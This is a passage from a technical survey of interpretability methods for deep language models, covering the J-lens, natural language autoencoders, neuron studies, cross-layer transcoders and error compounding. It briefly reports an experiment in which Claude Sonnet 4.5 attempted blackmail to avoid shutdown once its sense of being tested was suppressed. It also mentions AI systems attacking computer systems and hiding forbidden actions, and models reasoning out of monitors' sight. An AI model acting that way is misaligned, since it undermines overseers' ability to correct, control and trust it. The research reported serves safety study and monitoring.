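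A crosscoder can follow a feature whether or not the layers represent it in the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the work on the tuned lens, crosscoders and feature matching among the reasons researchers came to think that representations change between layers. This evidence is somewhat indirect. Two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. For example, one layer's dictionary might have a single feature for France, while the next layer's has separate features for French food and French politics. A failure to match features may therefore reflect the dictionaries more than the model.

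### The J-lens and the layers that hold words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens that translates between layers without learning to match the model's answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final vector at that position and all later ones. They average this response over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

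J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ replaces all the layers above ℓ. If the direction for France at layer 40 usually turns into a different direction by the last layer, J_ℓ makes that conversion, whereas using the logit lens assumes that none is needed. Including later positions in J_ℓ lets it pick up words that the model might use later in the text.

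Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of that sentence, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it showed the next token of the sentence. The tuned lens is less useful for finding these intermediate results because it learns to match the model's output and tends to show that output in earlier layers too.

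Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. They found three bands in Sonnet 4.5:

| Part of the model | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| Up to about 38% | Mostly noise |
| About 38% to 92% | Concepts related to the task, which often persist over many tokens |
| Above about 92% | The token the model is about to produce |

They compare the middle band to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialized processes at once. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

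Several experiments support the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the J-lens vector for its choice with the vector for another item, such as replacing soccer with rugby. The new item reached the model's top five predictions 88% of the time. They repeated the test with directions found by another method, splitting each into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials, although it held only 6–7% of the variance, while swapping the remainder worked in 5%. Removing the strongest J-lens directions across enough of the middle layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell.

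These results show that many middle layers hold content that researchers can put into words, but not whether those layers use the same code, since J_ℓ is different for each layer and could be undoing a large change. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues made a table of how similar every J-lens vector is to every other. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how closely the tables for different layers agree. The layers fell into three blocks that roughly match the bands above, with similar tables inside each block.

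The high agreement within the middle block means that concepts keep similar relations to one another there. For example, if France is close to Paris and far from algebra at layer 40, the same should hold at layer 80. But concepts could keep these relations while all their directions change. Elie points out in *J-space, open models* that rotating every vector in a layer leaves its table unchanged. That informal study, which an AI agent largely ran, found similar blocks in a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. The better evidence for stable directions is that the logit lens, which makes no conversion, captured much of the same content as the J-lens in Sonnet 4.5, though it was somewhat less reliable, particularly in earlier layers.

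Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the first third of the model may be blank either because the J-lens fails there or because those layers hold little content that the model could express in words. To test this boundary without the lens, they took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's input vector with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the residual stream changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This difference between layers makes it less likely that the boundary is just an artefact of the lens.

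Even in the middle layers, the J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. About 25 of its vectors are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. The rest includes much information about syntax and bookkeeping. Researchers may therefore be able to read many layers of a deep model in part but none completely.

### Descriptions in plain language

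Single words can be ambiguous, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published such a method in May. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a description. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the pair for making the difference as small as possible:

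loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction of h‖²

A description that leaves out important information should make the vector harder to recover. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. Training the pair on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text preceding each activation first brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

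An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. They also found a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the stream. The model then changed its rhyme only about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

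The main weakness of these descriptions is confabulation. For example, a description may correctly identify a text's subject as a historical dynasty but name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction score does not solve this problem. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which the initial summaries contained entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. The two copies can apparently use false sentences as a private code. A good score is therefore evidence that a description carries information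 about the vector, but not that a human reader would take the same information from it.

Each of these autoencoders also works on a single layer, somewhere from the middle to the later part of the model. Covering every layer this way would take a lot of compute. A 60-layer model would need 60 full-size verbalizers and 60 reconstructors. Each reconstructor includes only the layers up to the one it reconstructs, so they would range from one layer to 60. Together, the verbalizers and reconstructors would have as many layers as about 90 copies of the original model. The compute needed would grow with the square of the depth, or faster if the model also became wider. A J-lens needs only one matrix per layer, so it is a more practical way to compare layers, though its output is much less detailed.

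### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

If a layer's directions keep their meaning, researchers should be able to move a vector from one layer to another and get much the same effect. Shone and Dunlap tried this with neurons in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in November 2026. Neurons suit the experiment because each one has a fixed output direction. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds

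activation × w

to the residual stream. The activation changes with the text, but the vector w consists of weights that stay the same after training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They used the J-lens to find out which words each neuron's output vector promotes, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output vectors to other layers. If every layer had its own code, a vector that promotes "John" in one layer should promote something unrelated, or nothing in particular, in another. Their finding is the most direct evidence for a shared code, because they compared the effect of the same vector in different layers.

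The result is compatible with the failures of the logit lens. Each concept may keep mostly the same code while the stream holds different concepts at different layers, with few in the early layers that the output matrix can turn into words. Because the result is stated only for "most" cases, the code could still drift substantially in some layers. It is also unclear how well the result applies to models such as DeepSeek-V4, which mixes several residual streams between layers, because the usual reason to expect a shared code is that the stream carries vectors forward unchanged.

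Shone and Dunlap also revisited the objection that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output promotes "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The study therefore supports interpreting neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them.

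### Whether neurons were readable all along

This work was part of a wider dispute about neurons in the autumn of 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop some of the early evidence for superposition. His working hypothesis is now that most apparent mixtures of concepts had more ordinary causes.

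Cammarata's main example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that served as a test case for early interpretability research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, and many researchers attributed this to superposition. Cammarata instead blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers seem even less coherent. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with changes of the kind other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In that version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

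The experiment suggests that late layers can be unreadable for reasons that engineers can fix. If distance from the input were enough to scramble a representation, changing the architecture should not have helped so much. But the experiment used an image classifier, and it produced a readable new network without making the original readable. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, although he found that the least legible neurons had started with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones.

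Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger networks divided into particular kinds of car. If superposition had caused the mixtures, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated concepts to save space instead. He also describes neurons in language models that expand from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters.

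Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He acknowledges that the new figures depend on how weak an activation he includes and what he counts as a single job.

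Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts on each forward pass, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They grouped the remaining activations by how each neuron interacted with other parts of the network. Most neurons had a single role or one role that was far more important than the rest.

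Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, it estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting these estimates for a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description that just says "about geography" might distinguish a Colorado neuron's passages from random text but not from a Utah neuron's passages. The token-by-token test is better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons do, though it covers only their strong activations.

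*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply, pointed out that the sparsity results came from one model. It repeated the measurement on 23 open models, measuring what share of its neurons each model had to keep on a given token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In all four dense families (those without a mixture of experts), the share was smaller in larger models. For Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has many more neurons in total.

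Larger models use their neurons more selectively, which makes each neuron easier to describe, but explaining any single prediction involves more parts. In the Goodfire study, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer. At that rate, a 60-layer model would have 19,200 active neurons to explain for every token. This is compatible with Cammarata's main claim that individual neurons mean something, but it limits how much that helps in explaining a whole network.

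Superposition can occur in the residual stream even if individual neurons are readable. Deep models have far more neurons than stream dimensions, so even perfectly clear neurons would have to write in overlapping directions if most of their meanings were distinct. The 2026 neuron studies weaken the case that neurons are too mixed to interpret, but they don't show how later layers separate the many overlapping signals in the stream.

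### From reading a layer to explaining it

For some purposes, it is enough to know what a layer represents. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. When they removed the directions for these words, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term programme of fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards safety applications like this one.

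However, a list of a layer's contents does not explain how the model computed them. In the arithmetic example, the J-lens showed "nine" and later "seven", but not which heads brought the 3 and the exponent together, which neurons turned them into nine, or whether the model then subtracted two or reached seven by a separate route. Two networks could show the same words at the same layers but compute them differently.

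The J-lens also misses some of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked for the part of speech instead, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model evidently used the grammatical information both times, but the lens could detect it only when the question was about grammar. To explain what happens between two readable layers, researchers therefore also have to account for the parts of the stream that the lens does not cover.

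## How errors build up when layers are replaced by explanations

One way to explain what a model's layers do is to train a substitute for each MLP that is easier to interpret, run the model with the substitutes in place, and trace the computation through them. Comparing this model with the original shows how much the substitutes miss. Each substitute's input depends on the output of earlier ones, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

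### Replacing an MLP with features

The substitute is usually a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input. It has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Because a transcoder maps the MLP's input to its output, it shows what the MLP does, whereas a sparse autoencoder shows only what a vector contains.

Each feature reads from the residual stream with one vector, its encoder, and writes to it with another, its decoder. The direct influence of a feature s on a feature t in a later layer is then a simple product:

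influence of s on t = activation of s × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

If an earlier feature s has an activation of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of a later feature t. The influences of all earlier features add up, so researchers don't have to divide a neuron's nonlinear output among the paths that feed it.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a version that spans several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

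a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ lists the feature activations at layer ℓ, E_ℓ holds the encoders, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimated MLP output ŷ_ℓ combines contributions from features in layer ℓ and all earlier layers, with a separate decoder matrix D for each of those layers. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output at every layer and penalizes having many features active.

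The cross-layer design helps because models often repeat the same information across layers. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially with each layer, so later layers have to keep amplifying a piece of information for it to stay readable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features in a row that all meant Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' example about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

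A shorter path is easier to follow, but it may not match how the model works. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer version hides it.

Cross-layer transcoders also require a lot of compute in deep models. Every layer needs a decoder matrix for itself and for each later layer, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 matrices. That is 153 for 17 layers and 5,050 for 100 layers, whereas per-layer transcoders need 17 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on a single Nvidia H100 would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. They still found cross-layer transcoders at least as efficient as per-layer ones, because the cross-layer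 design needs far fewer features to reach the same quality.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. In what they call a replacement model, the transcoder's outputs replace the MLPs' outputs, while the attention heads work as before.

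The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. One reason for the mismatches is that the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations changed by its own earlier errors.

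To explain a particular answer, researchers therefore correct the replacement model for the prompt in question:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns and the scale factors of its normalization.
2. They compute which transcoder features are active on the recorded activations.
3. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate.
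4. They fix the attention patterns and scale factors at their recorded values.
5. They work backwards from the output and from each active feature to calculate how much every earlier feature, token and error term contributed to it.
6. They remove the nodes and connections that had little influence on the answer.

After step 4, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Steps 5 and 6 produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the answer and the connections between them. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections before pruning. Pruning typically keeps about 10% of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections.

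In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step route in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

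Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even in those cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

The error terms make the corrected model exact, but they don't explain anything. In the graph they appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs. When asked to write malware in a request with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

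Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the answer. In an example graph for "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

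Path length can explain most of this gap. If 80% of the input at each step comes from known sources, about 0.8ⁿ of the influence remains after n steps. This gives 0.60 for 2.3 steps, and the same calculation gives 0.40 for 3.7 steps at 78% per step. Both are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. A small unexplained share at each step can therefore become a large one over the whole explanation, and deeper models have room for more steps.

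Freezing the attention patterns also hides why a head attended to a particular token, as it does in path expansion. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the heads attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". When Haiku picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct.

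Researchers have since filled part of this gap by dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test of 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detected harm on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, which made the heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and a deep model has many heads to explain this way.

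Attribution graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features in Haiku promote declining to answer, and that other features suppress them when the question is about someone well known. To explain why the model made up a fact, a researcher would need to know why the features that promote declining stayed inactive.

### How errors add up

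Suppose every layer of a 100-layer replacement model adds an error 1% as large as the signal, and nothing changes the errors afterwards. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their squares add, and the total error is √100 × 1% = 10% of the signal. If they all point the same way, the total is 100%.

Later layers may also amplify or shrink the errors they receive. If each layer multiplies incoming error by g, and the errors all point the same way, the total after L layers is

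1% × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1))

If every layer amplifies incoming error by 5% (g = 1.05), the total error is 13% of the signal after 10 layers and about 26 times the signal after 100.

| Behaviour of the errors | After 10 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated directions | 3% | 10% |
| Same direction | 10% | 100% |
| Same direction, each layer shrinks incoming error by 5% | 8% | 20% |
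| Same direction, each layer amplifies incoming error by 5% | 13% | 2,600% |

All four cases would look acceptable in a 10-layer model, so success in shallow models is weak evidence about deep ones. The table also shows that the value of g matters more than the size of each error. With g = 1.05, a transcoder with half the error per layer would reach the same total error only about 14 layers later. With g = 0.95, the total would not exceed 20% however many layers the model had.

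Real transcoders have errors much larger than 1%. The best ones in *Circuit Tracing* had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. If these are squared errors, as in the training objective, the error was about a third as long as the MLP's output vector for the 18-layer model and nearly half as long for Haiku. The effect on the stream is smaller, since each MLP adds only part of what the stream contains.

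### Measurements of error growth

Ameisen and colleagues measured how errors spread by making the same change in the original 18-layer model and in its corrected replacement, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the effects at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch compounded over the following layers. The predicted direction of the effect became less accurate gradually, but its predicted size could be badly wrong.

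The errors in size resemble the amplifying case in the table, while the errors in direction grow more slowly and better fit the cases without amplification. Some of the amplification may come from the method rather than the model. The original model rescales its vectors at every layer, which limits how large a disturbance can become, but the corrected replacement uses scale factors fixed in advance. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the sizes diverged so much. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse in this test, so lower reconstruction error does not guarantee slower error growth.

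Trained models also appear to shrink some disturbances. Patrawala and colleagues found that when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its own contribution to compensate. The neuron study by Tigges and colleagues also supports this, since removing most of the neuron activations in a model's experts barely raised its prediction error. If each layer had strongly amplified the errors from the layers below, the prediction error should have risen much more. However, an explanation that replaces layers benefits from this correction only if it reproduces it.

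An experiment on an image model suggests that replacing many layers in sequence is harder than replacing a few. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer performed close to normal when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced all its layers at every position in the image. The number of layers replaced may not be the only reason, since the early layers, which process small patches of the image, seem particularly hard to imitate.

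Replacement models have improved since 2025, at least for small language models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a free software library for training cross-layer transcoders, achieved completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the transcoder for Llama took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. If 95% of the input at each step came from known sources, 81% of the influence would remain after a path of four steps and 36% after a path of 20.

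*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The figure in *Circuit Tracing* was 50%, but the two are hard to compare because the newer study used a small set of prompts about its own topic, while the older one excluded every prompt on which the model was confident. Neither result settles how errors would grow in a commercial model with 60 or 100 layers.

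Cammarata recommends studying the network's own neurons instead of substitutes. This would avoid reconstruction errors, though not mistakes in describing what the neurons do. When Ameisen and colleagues tried building graphs from strongly active neurons in 2025, both kinds of transcoder did better on all their measures. The more recent neuron studies used different models and better ways of describing neurons, so the comparison is worth repeating.

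### Proofs and the worst case

Testing a replacement model measures its errors only on the inputs tested. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, but it has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences of this requirement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of sequences right.

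The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest number, and it copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy, and measured each proof's length by how much computation it takes to check.

| Basis of the proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
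|---|---|---|
| Running the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splitting the model into its paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the explanation in full | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is so much shorter because it needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model gets all of those right, the way attention averages its inputs guarantees that it also gets related sequences with four different numbers right. The third proof is shorter still because it also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. Since that finding is only approximate, the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation omits has the worst possible effect, which is why the guarantee drops to 70.2%.

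More faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length, but the worst-case assumption soon became too pessimistic. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the pattern that the explanation describes is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so ignoring the other patterns does little harm. Gross and colleagues then tried to save computation by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

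Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and see it as a key obstacle to wider use of the method. It arose inside a single attention head, and every additional layer adds more multiplications that could combine errors. In the 100-layer example, even if the true total error was 10%, a proof would have to allow for 100% unless it could show that the errors point in unrelated directions. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to compound across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would be less certain but might remain useful in deeper models.

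*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two further papers that use compact proofs and recommends the approach for judging explanations as well as models. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a strong guarantee. By that standard, an explanation of a deep network would have to show why its small errors stay small.

### Training models to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the model itself easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers with most of the weights forced to zero, so each component connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as many parts as they could while maintaining performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged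 performance, so the model needed those parts.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are individually understandable, far more than in dense models. In principle, this could let researchers explain a circuit down to its individual connections.

A circuit in a sparse model is part of the model itself, so there is no transcoder to introduce reconstruction error. But most of a sparse model's weights do nothing, so it has to be larger than a dense model to perform equally well, and presumably takes more computation to train. The OpenAI researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections. And since the tasks were simple, a 16-fold reduction may not carry over to the behaviour of a large commercial model.

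A sparse model trained from scratch also doesn't explain a dense model that people already use. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert between their representations at each layer. Training rewards good predictions from every mixture of sparse and dense layers, so it penalizes errors that build up across consecutive sparse layers. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*, by contrast, learned to imitate MLPs only on the original model's activations.

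### The move away from complete explanations

By the end of 2026, two of the main research groups no longer prioritised complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

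Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of his reasons concern urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

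For these purposes, a partial reading of one layer can be more useful than an incomplete map of all of them. Methods that turn activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, don't rely on a chain of substitute layers, so errors can't build up from one layer to the next. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind as the basis for some of the monitors on its commercial models, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

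## Whether deeper models take more steps or smaller ones

A deeper model has more layers to explain, but how much harder it is to explain depends on what the extra layers do. They might allow deeper composition, in which layers build on the results of earlier ones to compute things a shallower model can't. In the puzzle about Bob, for example, a deeper model could follow a longer chain of people. Or the model might spread the same computation over more layers, each of which makes a smaller change.

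A model's effective depth is the number of its layers that build on one another's results instead of making small independent adjustments. If extra layers build on earlier ones, a model should use more layers on hard problems than on easy ones, and a deep model should compute things that have no counterpart in a shallow one. If extra layers only divide the same computation into smaller steps, each layer of a deep model should resemble the layer at the same relative position in a shallow one.

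### Skipping layers in Llama

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They chose maths because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to removing layers. They first compared the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to:

relative contribution of layer l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

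This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the layers' contributions also changed around the middle. In much of the first half, layers added vectors that pointed partly against the residual stream, which suggests that they were erasing information. From the middle onwards, they mostly strengthened information already in the stream. Comparing directions can miss new features, however, if a layer writes them while also erasing or strengthening old ones.

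Researchers tested whether later layers use what a layer adds by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changed. They recorded the largest change at any token in any problem, since a model might need some layers only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later contributions a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping late layers still affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping early ones. The late layers therefore matter to the predictions but depend little on one another.

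A second version of the test skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. The layers in the second half seem to refine the prediction of the next token instead of computing results that the model can reuse. The logit lens supports this interpretation, since its predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction at about the layer where the effects on later tokens fade.

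Ten problems are a small sample, and even taking the largest effect across them could miss a rare computation. The measurements also aren't fully independent, because a layer that adds little to the stream can only slightly change the input to later layers. But the same pattern appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama. Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception, in that its early layers seemed to gather information without building on one another until a single layer combined much of it.

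### Stages of inference

If many layers make similar adjustments, deleting one or swapping two should do little harm. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. They deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The first layer was the main exception, since deleting it ruined the predictions.

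From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on the previous few tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning and context | Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
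| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

One test of the ensemble idea used neuron activations to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Groups of neurons gave better predictions than any single neuron. This resembles the voting that Veit and colleagues described in residual networks for images.

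The stages combine both hypotheses. Later stages need the results of earlier ones, while layers within a stage can largely do the same job. Busigin and Pinter (2026) have since traced part of the first stage in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They found that Llama 2 7B assembles English words mainly in layer 1, where attention brings in information from the earlier pieces of a word and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The order of these two sublayers matters, even though the order of many middle layers hardly does.

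Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages over many tokens. Some of the robustness may also have come from dropout in GPT-2's training. A model that keeps 90% of its accuracy on ordinary text could still lose the ability to solve hard problems, because most tokens in that text don't require long computations. Csordás and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but made it worse at maths.

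### Whether harder problems use more layers

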